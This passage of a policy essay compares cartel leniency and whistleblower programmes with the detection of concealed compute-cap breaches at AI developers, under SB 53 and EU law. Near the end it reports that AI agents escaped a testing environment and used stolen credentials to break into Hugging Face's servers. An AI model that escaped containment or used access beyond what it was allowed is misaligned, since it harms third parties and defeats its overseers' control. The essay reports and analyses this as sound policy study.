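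The US Justice Department's antitrust reward programme had apparently made only one payment by early December 2026, a $1 million reward in the EBlock case. The reward was about 30 percent of the company's fine, according to Sidley's *Million-Dollar U.S. DOJ Antitrust Reward Underlines Broader and Growing Commitment*. At the same rate, a $100 million fine would yield a $30 million reward. Britain's competition authority caps its rewards at £250,000.

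An American informant takes a bigger risk, because any reward depends on the government winning the case and collecting a fine. The National Whistleblower Center, which campaigns for informants, argues that Congress still needs to make antitrust rewards mandatory and enforceable in court.

### Do rewards speed up confessions?

Glad argues that rewards put pressure on companies because an employee may report while managers are still deliberating. Suppose five innocent employees know about a cartel and each has a 2 percent chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one reports it is about 10 percent. If rewards raise each employee's chance to 6 percent, the chance that at least one reports rises to about 27 percent. That is above the 23 percent threshold in the earlier example, so a board that knows about the cartel should now confess.

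A board can't respond to this pressure if it doesn't know about the cartel. It needs an employee to report the cartel internally, and the reward may persuade that employee to tell the government instead. Rewards should therefore increase confessions from companies that already know about their cartels, but may reduce them from companies that don't.

Krotoski and Sidhu worry that companies will lose these internal reports. They cite a 2024 survey by the accounting firm EY in which more than half of employees doubted that their company would deal with misconduct they reported, and nearly half feared retaliation. But the survey shows that many employees distrusted internal channels before the antitrust rewards existed. Some of the people who now approach the government would have told nobody without the rewards.

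Others would have told the wrong person, as the anonymous employee at Bumble Bee did. A tip to the government might have ended that cartel sooner.

The 120 days allowed to employees who tell their company first partly protect internal reporting. Mondaq's *DOJ Announces First Ever Antitrust Whistleblower Award* adds that more people become eligible after the 120 days, which gives the company another reason to hurry.

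It is less clear whether an employee can still collect a reward if the company acts on the employee's report and applies for leniency first. King & Spalding's *The Antitrust Division's New Whistleblower Rewards Program* warns that employees will probably become ineligible once their company has a marker. If so, an employee who reports internally could lose the reward because the company responded well. But a panel report by the law firm Axinn notes that the programme's founding memorandum allows rewards alongside Type A leniency. The Justice Department could remove much of employees' incentive to bypass their companies by confirming that those who report internally can still collect a share of the other cartel members' fines.

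Even if rewards for informants lead fewer companies to confess, the authorities may still catch more cartels. A company that confesses can usually give prosecutors more evidence than one employee can, but an informant inside an active cartel allows prosecutors to use wiretaps and undercover operations while the members are still talking to each other.

The evidence from 2026 comes mostly from officials promoting the programme. Glad described a surge in submissions, including many credible tips, but gave no figures. JD Supra's *DOJ Antitrust Division Announces First-Ever Whistleblower Reward* quotes an official who saw "a frenzy of people coming forward". These accounts suggest that employees have noticed the rewards, but they aren't evidence that companies are confessing sooner.

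Glad also reported that the Antitrust Division filed 24 percent more criminal cases in the 2025 financial year than in the year before. That year ended less than three months after the programme began, so rewards can explain little of the increase. Total prison time in the Division's cases rose by more than 1,200 percent over the same period, which could itself frighten people into confessing.

A fairer test would compare large cartels with small ones. Informants get no reward if the government recovers less than $1 million, so the programme should have little effect on small local cartels. If leniency applications after July 2025 rose much more among large cartels than small ones, rewards would be a likely cause. The Justice Department has the data to check this and could publish the totals without identifying any applicant.

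## How long firms take to confess

Rewards for informants put the most pressure on a board that knows about a cartel but has not decided what to do. Few firms reveal how long they take between discovering a cartel and first approaching an authority, so this time to filing is hard to measure. Seven firms in the earlier cases have at least a plausible discovery date.

| Firm | Discovery | First approach to an authority | Time to filing |
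|---|---|---|---|
| Christie's | Davidge's file reaches its lawyers, around the end of 1999 | Apparently the next day in the US, 24 January 2000 in Europe | About a day in the US, at most a month in Europe |
| Sotheby's | 28 January 2000, if its directors learned from Christie's statement | 4 February 2000, by telephone | One week |
| Volkswagen | 23 June 2016, if the steel raid revealed the talks | 4 July 2016 | 11 days |
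| Lufthansa | After 10 October 2005, if its lawyers did not yet know then | 7 December 2005 | At most about eight weeks |
| Chicken of the Sea | July 2015, if Thai Union learned from the subpoena | By October 2015 | At most about three months |
| Stolt-Nielsen | January 2002 | November 2002 | About ten months |
| Bumble Bee | January 2012, if Lindberg's knowledge counts | None before the July 2015 subpoenas | More than three years without filing |

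A court ruled on the discovery date only for Stolt-Nielsen. Most of the other intervals would be longer if someone outside the conspiracy had known earlier, as may have happened at Christie's in 1995. The one-week interval for Sotheby's ends with a telephone call, and the formal application followed nine months later. MAN, Boliden Odda and Daimler have no usable discovery date.

Most of the quick firms were already under pressure from a subpoena, a raid or a rival's confession. Even Stolt-Nielsen, which had moved slowly for ten months, called the Justice Department within two days of a newspaper article. Lufthansa is the exception, if the eight-week figure is right. Fear of exposure seems to have affected how fast firms confessed more than the amount of work involved did, though seven famous cases are weak evidence for this.

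### Is 48 hours realistic?

Freshfields advises firms to decide whether to seek a marker within 48 hours if possible. Of the seven firms, only Christie's seems to have moved that fast, and the subpoena required it to hand over the file anyway.

The advice covers only the decision to reserve a place, which needs little evidence. Firms can also do much of the work before they have a cartel to report. Freshfields tells them to consider who has the authority to decide and whose advice that person must seek. A company that hasn't settled this in advance may spend the two days looking for directors who can be reached and weren't involved in the cartel, when it could have made the decision in an afternoon.

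The risk of delaying depends on what the other cartel members are doing. In Zhou's European data, firms that had not yet confessed did so at a rate of about 0.1 percent per week when no related market was under investigation. If a firm has five partners that each file at that rate, the chance that at least one files before it does is about 0.14 percent over two days and 19 percent over ten months. At that rate, a firm that finds an old memo when no related market is under investigation can take a week to review it with little risk.

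A raid, a newspaper article or anything else that alerts one firm often alerts the others too. If each partner's weekly chance of filing rises to 5 percent, the risk that one of them files first is about 7 percent over two days and two-thirds over a month. The firm usually can't tell whether its partners have been alerted, as Volkswagen couldn't when it filed months after Daimler.

A firm needs so little information to get a marker that, once it is sure it wants to confess, it has hardly any reason to wait. The longer delays make more sense if the firm is still deciding whether to confess.

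### What fills the interval

Lawyers first try to establish whether there was a cartel. Cleary Gottlieb's *Is the Continued Success of Leniency in Cartel Cases in Danger* warns that applying on unreliable or incomplete facts can do more harm than good. An authority that feels misled may withdraw the firm's leniency and still use the evidence the firm supplied. A confession that covers only part of the conduct can start a further investigation in which the firm has no protection. These are good reasons to finish the internal investigation before the full application, but weaker reasons to delay a marker.

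The investigation may also be needed to persuade the client to report. According to *Strategic Considerations in Deciding to Seek Leniency*, some clients instinctively want to fight the government and reject advice to report until an extensive investigation convinces them of how serious the conduct was. Sometimes these clients are right and there was no violation. Other clients want to do the right thing and need much less persuading.

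The firm then needs its witnesses, who often hold key positions. WilmerHale's *Disincentives to Leniency* (2018) describes how disruptive it is to make them available for interviews around the world. A careful firm will want to know whether they will talk before it files, because it must keep cooperating with the authority afterwards. Some may want their own lawyers first, which takes more time.

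Estimating the fine is fairly mechanical, because authorities publish their methods. Damages are much harder to predict, because they depend on how far the cartel raised prices, which economists can argue about for years. In the running example damages were 30 percent of the fine, but some of Jaspers's Dutch interviewees said they can reach four or five times the fine.

If damages are *k* times the fine, and customers recover them whenever the cartel comes to light, confessing first costs *k* fines. Staying silent costs 1 + *k* fines if the cartel is exposed anyway, which happens with probability *p*. Confession is therefore cheaper only when *p* is above *k*/(1 + *k*). This threshold is the familiar 23 percent when *k* is 0.3 but 80 percent when *k* is 4, so a firm expecting damages that large should confess only if exposure is very likely.

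The law can lower this threshold by protecting the firm that confesses. Linklaters explains that in the EU this firm is liable mainly to its own direct and indirect purchasers, and to other victims only if the remaining members can't pay them in full. If this halves the bill in the last example, the threshold falls from 80 to 40 percent. Britain's competition authority has proposed giving the first applicant full immunity from damages claims, which would reduce the threshold to zero. The European Commission firmly opposes the idea, according to Jones Day's *No Blankets Allowed* (2026). Full immunity would probably bring in more confessions, but it could leave some victims without compensation if the other members couldn't pay.

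A firm whose cartel crossed borders also has to choose where to file. Of the 66 jurisdictions in an OECD survey, 61 have a leniency programme, and applying in one does not reserve the firm's place in line in the others. Freshfields' *European Commission Says Leniency Returns* notes that no single filing yet covers several authorities. Filing in one country first can expose the firm in another, so lawyers prefer to file everywhere at about the same time, as Lufthansa did. All the applications may then have to wait for the slowest one.

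If the cartel is still running, the firm must decide whether to withdraw at once. According to Freshfields' *Dealing with any on-going cartel contacts*, a sudden withdrawal may alert the other members, and one of them may confess first, but carrying on increases the penalties the firm and its employees face, including criminal ones in some countries. Even deciding whether to attend the next trade association meeting is difficult, because staying away can also alert the other members.

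A firm that investigates for six months before contacting the authority has to choose between alerting its cartel partners and knowingly letting the crime continue. Filing quickly largely avoids this choice, because the firm can then ask the authority how to withdraw without tipping off the others.

A firm can also end its cartel without reporting it. Covington's *The Decline and Fall of the Leniency Programme in Europe* (2018) tells boards to end a cartel immediately but notes that they have no matching legal duty to report it. The American promptness rule gives a board that plans never to confess no reason to report, because the board has nothing to lose under it.

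### Delays after a cartel has ended

Enforcers like to describe leniency as a race to apply. Gärtner and Zhou (2012) tested this in *Delays in Leniency Application*, using European Commission decisions. They started with 110 cartels and dropped 14, mostly because the application dates were unknown. In 78 of the remaining 96, at least one firm applied for leniency.

Firms showed little sign of racing to apply for leniency. Over three quarters of the first applications came after the cartel had ended, and nearly 40 percent came at least a year later. More than half came after a dawn raid, when the Commission already knew about the cartel. Among the 78 cartels with applications, the median delay was 6 months, but a few firms took several years, which raised the mean to 14 months.

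A firm could wait because it could still apply for immunity after the cartel collapsed, as long as no other member had confessed and the Commission had not uncovered the cartel. Gärtner and Zhou suggest that a firm might hold off to avoid attracting attention, while keeping the option to confess later.

These figures probably exaggerate how long firms hesitated. Any gap after the cartel's end counts as a delay, so if a raid ended a cartel on Monday and a member confessed the following week, that confession is among the three quarters counted as delayed. However, for cartels that ended before the EU had a leniency programme, the figures count the delay only from the programme's first day, 18 July 1996, which makes it shorter than the time since the cartel ended.

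### Did the 2002 reform speed things up?

Before the Commission began to guarantee immunity in February 2002, it could decide how much to reduce even the first applicant's fine. Gärtner and Zhou used a hazard model to estimate whether firms applied sooner under the guarantee.

The model describes the rate of first leniency applications among cartels that have ended and that nobody has yet confessed to. After a delay of *t* months, the rate is *h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × e^(β*x*). The baseline *h*₀(*t*) can take any shape, so the model need not assume that firms become more or less likely to confess over time. In the simplest version, *x* is 1 under the 2002 rules and 0 under the 1996 rules, and β measures how the rate differs between them.

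Gärtner and Zhou estimated β by comparing each cartel, at the moment it produced its first application, with all the others that had reached the same delay without applying. The baseline is the same for all and cancels out. They found a β of 0.705, and e^0.705 is about 2.02, so the application rate roughly doubled. If only two cartels had yet to apply, one under each set of rules, the chance that the one under the 2002 rules would apply next would be 2.02/(1 + 2.02), or 67 percent.

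The estimated doubling is rather imprecise. Its standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval from a 32 percent increase to slightly more than triple the old rate. When Gärtner and Zhou added controls for the economy, the industry, the Commission's staff and other factors, their estimates ranged from about two to four times the old rate.

They also estimated the chance of a delay of at least a year. They report a fall of 116 percent, which is impossible for a probability and comes from reading the coefficient of one kind of model as if it belonged to another. Their coefficients actually imply a fall from about 53 to 24 percent, which is still large. (These shares include cartels in which nobody ever applied.)

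Some of the improvement may come from the choice of sample, which leaves out cartels first reported after 2 April 2008, when the Commission published proposals to make damages claims easier. A cartel that ended in 2007 could therefore show a delay of little more than a year at most, and the slowest firms under the new rules could not appear. That would make firms look quicker to confess under the new rules than they were.

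Gärtner and Zhou tested whether the reform's real date explained the data better than false dates before and after it. When they moved the date in six-month steps, two false dates fitted better than the real one. They attribute each of these better fits to a single cartel with an unusually long delay, but the result is not very secure if one cartel can change it. When they used twelve-month steps, the real date fitted best.

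They then contradict themselves in their conclusion. They report support for the hypothesis that delays tend to be shorter after the new programme, but in the next sentence they report no support for the hypothesis that the programme "shortens delay". They may have meant that delays fell but that they could not prove the reform was the cause. A drafting error is at least as likely, since they say in their introduction that the new programme speeds up applications, and this is a discussion paper with other errors. The safer reading is that after 2002 firms confessed sooner, and that the reform probably contributed.

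### Six years from joining to confessing

Zhou's later study measures from a much earlier point, the date a firm joined the cartel (or 18 July 1996, if it joined before then). Firms that eventually applied took 314 weeks on average, or about six years. The cartel was presumably making them money for most of that time, so the figure mainly describes how long a cartel can stay attractive to its members.

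Zhou also measured the time between successive applications in the same cartel and found a mean of 32 weeks and a median of 16. A second firm often doesn't know that a first has filed, and it can still earn a good discount months later, which may explain why the gaps are longer than the few days we might expect in a race. In the truck cartel alone, firms that applied for reductions and cooperated saved about €1.5 billion, according to Competition Policy International (2019).

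| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gärtner and Zhou | The cartel ends, or the EU programme begins if later | First application | Median 6 months, mean 14 |
| Zhou, time to applying | A firm joins, or the EU programme begins if later | That firm's application | Mean 314 weeks |
| Zhou, time between applications | One member applies | The next member applies | Median 16 weeks, mean 32 |
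| Time to filing | Someone outside the conspiracy discovers the cartel | The firm first approaches an authority | Not measured by either study |

Neither study records when a firm's lawyers or directors found out about the cartel, so neither can distinguish boards that knew and delayed from boards that didn't know. Measuring the time from discovery to filing would require dates from internal investigations, which firms share with authorities in confidence, if at all.

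Confessions after a raid give a rough estimate of how long firms take. Directors who knew nothing learn that day that the Commission suspects a cartel, so the raid is the latest plausible date of discovery. In Zhou's data, 54 percent of all applications came after an investigation had opened, and the application rate stayed high for the first 15 weeks. Firms under pressure can therefore find facts, question witnesses and decide within about three months. The data don't show how long firms take without that pressure, and they leave out every raided firm that chose to contest the case.

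### Firms that find a cartel and say nothing

The best evidence on firms that stay silent comes from Jaspers's interviews in the Netherlands with 17 competition lawyers, 6 in-house lawyers, and 11 executives and directors with experience of cartels. The experienced competition lawyers regarded leniency applications as the exception. Seven of the 11 executives and directors had decided against applying.

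When firms did confess, a merger or a change of management often prompted it. One lawyer said a company has to get rid of "skeletons in the closet" before a sale. Many of these applications concerned cartels that had already ended. Of the four executives and directors who pursued leniency, two wanted to change how their firms did business and two wanted to hurt the other cartel members. One of them described a dominant firm that was both his supplier and his competitor and had been putting pressure on him for years.

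An in-house lawyer described a case where the firm discovered a cartel but did not report it. An internal investigation found signs of illegal regional agreements, and the lawyers mapped them in detail and discussed them with the head of legal in Germany. Someone drafted a leniency application, but the firm never filed it because it had hardly any written evidence, "nothing but suspicions really".

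The interviewees gave Jaspers five main reasons for staying silent:

- The firm may have too little evidence to win leniency.
- Competitors may punish it afterwards. In one market where firms worked together on many lawful projects, an in-house lawyer expected the others to treat a confessing firm "like dirt".
- Some managers think it is wrong to betray people they regard as colleagues, even when their lawyer tells them it is in their interest.
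- The investigation and application cost money and management time straight away, while a fine is uncertain and years off.
- Customers may sue for damages.

Of these reasons, a lack of evidence is the hardest for outsiders to judge, because it may mean that there was no cartel or that the conspirators were careful. A board that would rather not confess can also use it as an excuse, since a firm that stops looking early will have little evidence. The social reasons matter because no change to fines or discounts directly addresses them. A firm that depends on its competitors for half its projects could lose more by angering them than it saves in fines.

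Staying silent is risky, though it sometimes works. Firms pursued leniency in four of the 11 executives' cases and stayed silent in the other seven. Six of the 11 cases ended in a fine, so even if all four leniency cases did, authorities caught at least two of the silent ones. At least one silent case ended without a fine, since there were seven silent cases and only six fines.

The seven refusals don't show what share of firms stay silent. Jaspers found the interviewees through a lawyers' association and personal recommendations, and multinationals were especially likely to decline an interview. The sample may therefore lean towards smaller firms, where the director often took part in the cartel and had nothing to discover. The unfiled application more closely resembles the case of a large company whose lawyers find out first.

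### Why known delays look too short

Researchers can measure how long a firm took to confess only if it eventually applied for leniency, so firms can seem to confess faster than they do. Suppose ten firms discover their own cartels. Three confess after a month, two after a year, and five never do. The median delay among the five that confess is one month, but only three of the ten firms confess within the first eleven months.

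Hazard models can include silent firms by treating them as not having applied by the end of the study, as Gärtner and Zhou did with cartels the Commission caught without a confession. But the models can't include cartels that nobody outside the firm ever learned about, and those probably differ from the rest. If firms stay silent because there are few documents, the cartels they keep secret will also be the hardest for inspectors to prove.

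Firms may mostly report cartels that they lose little by giving up. Stephan and Nikpay suggest that most reporting may concern cartels that have already ended or are very likely to be caught. They rely mainly on figures for 40 international cartels, of which 53 percent ended before anyone applied for leniency and 6 percent ended afterwards. Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of cartels out of 40, so Stephan and Nikpay may have left out cases with unclear dates. The remaining 41 percent presumably ended around the time of the application or could not be classified, so the figures do not show that leniency almost never ends an active cartel.

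Stephan's *An Empirical Assessment of the European Leniency Notice* similarly found that under the 1996 rules, immunity and discounts went mainly to members of cartels that were failing or had failed. Most of these cases followed, or roughly coincided with, an American investigation of the same conduct. *An Empirical Assessment of the European Commission's Cartel Prosecutions, 2010–2019* reports that in about half of the cartels, firms appeared to have stopped colluding before the whistleblower came forward. This share is lower than the three quarters Gärtner and Zhou found, but the periods and methods differ too much to call the difference an improvement.

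It is easier for a firm to confess to a cartel that has already ended. The firm gives up no future profits, has no partners to deceive, and may no longer employ the people responsible. But it also has less reason to hurry, because waiting does not lengthen the offence.

### Have confessions increased since 2024?

Leniency applications fell in most years from 2015 to 2020 and then recovered. OECD (2025) figures, which exclude the United States, show increases of 12 percent in 2021, 23 percent in 2022 and 58 percent in 2023, when the total of 383 was the highest since 2016. Applications then fell 20 percent in 2024. Compounding the yearly changes puts 2024 about 6 percent below 2019 and 37 percent below 2015.

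The European Commission's own numbers seem to have moved differently. Vasant and Hirst (2024), in *US, EU cartel enforcers seeing uptick in immunity applications*, quote the Commission's cartel director as saying in October 2024 that applications had risen for the fourth year in a row. The Commission's *Report on Competition Policy 2025* (2026) mentions only a "significant number" of applications for 2025. Jones Day adds that Asian companies have started applying to the Commission again after several years in which none did.

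A&O Shearman's *Strengthening investigative powers signifies a continued appetite for enforcement* counts 26 immunity or leniency cases decided in 2025, up from 21 in 2024. But authorities usually take years to decide a case, so most of those firms probably applied well before 2024. The recovery up to 2023 is well documented, but the evidence for a further rise since 2024 is therefore mostly officials' descriptions of their own programmes.

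A rise in leniency applications could mean that firms confess faster after discovering a cartel, that more firms discover cartels, or that more members of each cartel apply after the first. Vasant and Hirst report that Manish Kumar, then the top American cartel enforcer, said applicants tend to "lose the race" because another member has already confessed. Some of those firms may have lost because their boards spent months deciding whether to confess, and others because only the people involved knew about the cartel.

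## Concealed breaches inside an AI developer

A few people inside an AI developer could secretly break another kind of agreement, such as a limit on the computing power used to train one model. No binding international limit of this kind appears to exist. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, imposes duties on developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but it doesn't ban such training. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) proposes letting the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input, but this is so far only a recommendation.

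The case below is therefore invented. We can use an analogy with cartels to consider who might notice a hidden breach and what might stop them from acting, but the analogy is not evidence of how AI developers behave. If competing developers agreed on the cap among themselves, their lawyers would also have to check whether the agreement was legal, because the European Commission has fined carmakers for colluding over technology.

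### A training run above the cap

Suppose several governments agree that no developer may use more than 10²⁷ operations to train a model, and that developers must report their large runs. Three executives at one developer want a stronger model. They order a run of 2 × 10²⁷ operations, and the company reports a total just under the cap.

If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, the run takes 200,000 chips about 116 days, or 556 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $1.1 billion. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, it draws 300 megawatts throughout.

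A cartel needs far fewer people and resources than an unlawful training run. Tennant's notes on the auction houses' agreement filled three pages, and four people knew about the agreement. The people who run a data centre would know that 200,000 chips were in use, but they may see nothing wrong, because a lawful run would use the same chips in the same way and stop after about 58 days. The executives only have to conceal the difference between the computation the run used and the total they reported.

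Developers divide their work differently, but staff would ordinarily see something like this:

| Staff | What they see | What they probably don't see |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster operators | Which jobs use which chips, and for how long | The total the company reported |
| Finance staff | Bills for chips, electricity and rented capacity | The purpose of each job |
| Security staff | Who can enter the project and open its files | How large the run is |
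| Evaluators | What the finished model can do | How much computing power went into it |
| Lawyers | The agreement and the company's report | The cluster's logs |
| Directors | Budgets and management's summaries | Most of the underlying records |

Recognising this breach mostly takes two numbers, whereas recognising a cartel can take legal judgement, as Nannes's doubts about the tanker memo showed. The operators have one number and the lawyers have the other. An operator who knew both could find the breach with simple arithmetic. Someone in finance might also find it, because the bill would be about twice what the report implied.

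Evaluators are in a weaker position. They might wonder why the model is so much better than its reported size suggests, but better data or training methods could explain that. They may also see the model only after the run has finished, or never, if the executives keep it for internal use.

Legitimate secrecy makes concealed breaches harder to discover. Developers have good reasons to restrict information about their largest projects, which competitors and foreign governments would like to steal. But a rule that gives each team only the information it needs also prevents lawyers from seeing the logs and operators from seeing the report. Staff who have been told that a project is confidential can easily attribute anything odd about it to the secrecy.

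If an operator works out that a breach has occurred, the company may still not count as having discovered it. Under the American leniency rule, the company's time to report would start only when a lawyer, director or compliance officer heard about the breach.

### How many people could report it

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counted the people that developers publicly credited for three well-known models: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3, and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. The counts probably leave out many other possible witnesses, such as data centre staff and suppliers. The GPT-4 figure excludes Microsoft, which helped with the training infrastructure.

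Most contributors to a large run would not know its total size, so these numbers probably overstate how much harder it is to hide than a cartel. Suppose everyone who can recognise the breach has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it. The chance of at least one report would be about 94 percent if all 287 GPT-4 contributors could recognise the breach, but only about 10 percent if 10 could.

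Baker and colleagues propose letting employees confidentially view some of the claims their employer makes to inspectors. If 100 people could compare those claims with what they had seen, the chance that someone would report a breach would rise to about 63 percent. The real figure would probably be lower, because coworkers tend to share loyalties and fear the same boss.

Automation, by contrast, lowers the chance of a report, because fewer people will be around to notice a breach as AI systems take over more engineering work. If the 100 informed employees became 20, the chance would fall to about 18 percent. Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain as leaders, overseers and data centre staff. In this example, the leaders are the least useful witnesses, since three of them ordered the run.

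### What verification researchers propose

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification for rules on large-scale AI. Three monitor the chips, using built-in features, taps on the network or physical sensors. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The chip-based layers still need a lot of research, so governments could use the people-based ones sooner.

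*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also rates whistleblower programmes and interviews by international inspectors as highly feasible within a year. That rating covers how soon governments could set them up, not how many violations they would catch. Baker and colleagues, who drew on published research and 18 expert interviews, say their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are.

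Both papers are mainly about agreements between states, where a government may itself be behind the violation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore suggests offering whistleblowers asylum and interviewing staff on neutral ground. If three executives are deceiving their own government and others, an employee needs job protection more than asylum.

Interviews may be more useful in this example than whistleblowing. Baker and colleagues hope that people who collude will struggle to lie convincingly to an inspector, but most of the staff here would not know about the breach and would have no reason to lie. An inspector could find it by asking an operator how long the run lasted and comparing the answer with the company's report. Baker and colleagues would keep the questions within a narrow, agreed scope to protect trade secrets. They advise against developing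 better lie detectors, which governments could abuse.

Others may learn of a breach before inspectors do. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national agencies.

### Which of the cartel triggers carry over

Compliance work carries over best to an AI developer because a computing cluster normally records its own jobs, whereas an auditor looking for a cartel depends on whatever the conspirators wrote down. The auditor could add up the chip-hours and compare the total with what was reported. Baker and colleagues also suggest financial audits and sanity checks. If a major AI company claimed to have spent $1 billion of computing power on weather simulations, for example, an inspector should ask why. They treat both as supplements to stronger methods.

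An internal investigation could begin with the same kind of unexplained detail that exposed the tanker cartel. For example, a finance manager might ask why a project cost twice its budget, which would give the lawyers who looked into it a reason to request the logs. This works only if the manager asks someone other than the executives who ordered the run.

A new head of infrastructure would also want to know what the cluster had been doing, and would have no involvement of their own to hide. But they might be less willing to confess than a manager who inherits a cartel that has already ended. That manager's company would give up little by confessing, whereas an illegally large model could keep earning money for years, and confessing might mean withdrawing it.

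Mergers could expose a breach more easily than they expose cartels. Buyers doing due diligence tend to miss a sales director's emails, but they routinely read contracts for chips, electricity and data centres. A company that rents out computing power could also expose a breach, because its engineers see the hardware and do not work for the executives who ordered the breach.

A raid in a related market is the trigger that applies least well to AI developers, but an official inquiry would still make lawyers read the company's files. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announced a lawsuit alleging that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. A developer defending a case like that has to examine its own records, and its lawyers might find a breach that the lawsuit doesn't cover.

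But a raid also makes cartel members fear that their partners will expose them, and a developer that breaks a cap alone has no partner. In the earlier illustration, removing the partner would cut the chance of exposure after a raid from 32 to 15 percent, below the 23 percent at which confessing became worthwhile. For the developer, that threshold would be higher than 23 percent unless the governments behind the cap created a leniency programme, because without one it could not win immunity by confessing.

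Speed is another difference. Stolt-Nielsen took ten months to call the authorities, but a training run could finish in less than four, and the developer would still have the model afterwards.

### Reporting a breach under California law

SB 53, signed in September 2025, protects some AI company employees who report dangers or violations. According to the text of the state's Labor Code published by FindLaw, a developer may not retaliate against a "covered employee" for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company about either of two things:

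- a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk
- a violation of SB 53's own rules for developers

LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The boundary is vague. An evaluator probably qualifies, but a cluster operator or an accountant may not. However, California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a violation of the law, including SB 53, to a government agency. The operator's protection therefore depends heavily on whether the oversized run was illegal.

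It might not be, because SB 53 does not cap training. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident, of a few specified kinds, will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An operator who knows only that a run was too long could hardly show such a risk.

But large developers (those with revenue above $500 million) must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. If the developer had written the cap into its framework, breaking the cap would probably violate SB 53, and any employee could safely report it. An employee would be much less protected if the cap existed only in an international agreement that no legislature had turned into law.

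Large developers must also have an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates, and share reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except that a report doesn't go to any officer or director accused in it. This exclusion is an improvement on Stolt-Nielsen and Bumble Bee, where a conspirator heard the evidence first.

But the exception applies only if the employee accuses a particular officer or director, and an operator may not know who ordered the run. The report could then go to all the officers and directors, including the three executives. Quarterly updates are also slow for this kind of breach. If the report arrived just after one, the directors might not hear about it for another three months, by which time a 116-day run would be more than three-quarters finished. The law allows a company to tell them sooner,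 which would be sensible.

LawAI criticises the state's penalty for retaliation, which is at most $10,000, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53. That amount is negligible for a developer with billions in revenue. A lawsuit by a dismissed employee is a bigger threat. Once the employee shows that their report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

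The protection does not cover contractors, who do a lot of safety testing at AI companies. The section also offers whistleblowers no reward, unlike the American antitrust programme. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, notes that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, so these limits may matter beyond California.

### Reporting a breach under EU law

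The EU protects more people. Its 2019 Whistleblowing Directive protects contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. Koivula and Koch, who work on AI policy and support for AI whistleblowers, explain that the directive explicitly covers violations of the AI Act from 2 August 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons* reproduces the one-sentence article that links the two laws. Some countries may be slow to apply the directive to AI.

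An internal channel has to acknowledge a report within seven days and respond within three months. Employees can also report to an authority without telling the company. They can go to the press in narrower circumstances, for example if nobody has dealt with the report or the public is in imminent danger.

The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the developers of general-purpose models, accepts anonymous reports through its website. The Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes a secure inbox where officials can ask follow-up questions without learning who the person is. This could help an operator who has noticed only part of a breach, because an official who holds the company's report could supply the rest. The Office aims to confirm receipt within seven working days and to decide within fourteen whether the case falls within its remit, according to eucrim's *Commission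 Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

The Office can also act on the information it receives. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to demand documents, examine models and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

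The AI Act does not cap training either, so a report about an oversized run would be protected only if the employee reasonably believed that the run also broke one of the Act's rules. Koivula and Koch add that it is unclear whether the directive covers risks that arise only from using a model inside the company, where a secret model would probably stay.

Legal protection may also do little if employees expect nothing to happen after they report a breach. Preliminary research by the AI Whistleblower Initiative found that very few people working at AI companies trust the government to respond to reports quickly and knowledgeably. One said they would not approach a regulator without knowing whom to contact.

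### What OpenAI disclosed about its own agents

In the clearest recent case of an AI company disclosing its own lapse, OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The agents were looking for information they needed for a task. OpenAI then brought in METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

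Calling in an outside investigator is what a board should do when it suspects a cartel, but this case provides little evidence of whether a company would confess to a breach that its own leaders had ordered. No executive had a plan to hide when the agents broke in. Hugging Face could also have gone public itself, whereas an oversized training run has no outside victim whose server logs would reveal it.

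SB 53 apparently did not require the disclosure. The state said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Loss of control over a model, for example, counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These deadlines are much more precise than the American antitrust rule, which requires only promptness.

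OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The governor's November recommendations would expand incident reporting and require independent checks during training as well as before release. Checks during training would matter more for the invented breach, because an inspector could compare the running total with the cap before the developer finished the model.

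*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports an allegation by a watchdog group, the Midas Project. The group said in September that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publish, including on the danger of losing control of its models. Outsiders can detect this kind of lapse by checking whether a promised document has appeared, but they can't check the size of a training run that way.

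### The dismissals at OpenAI

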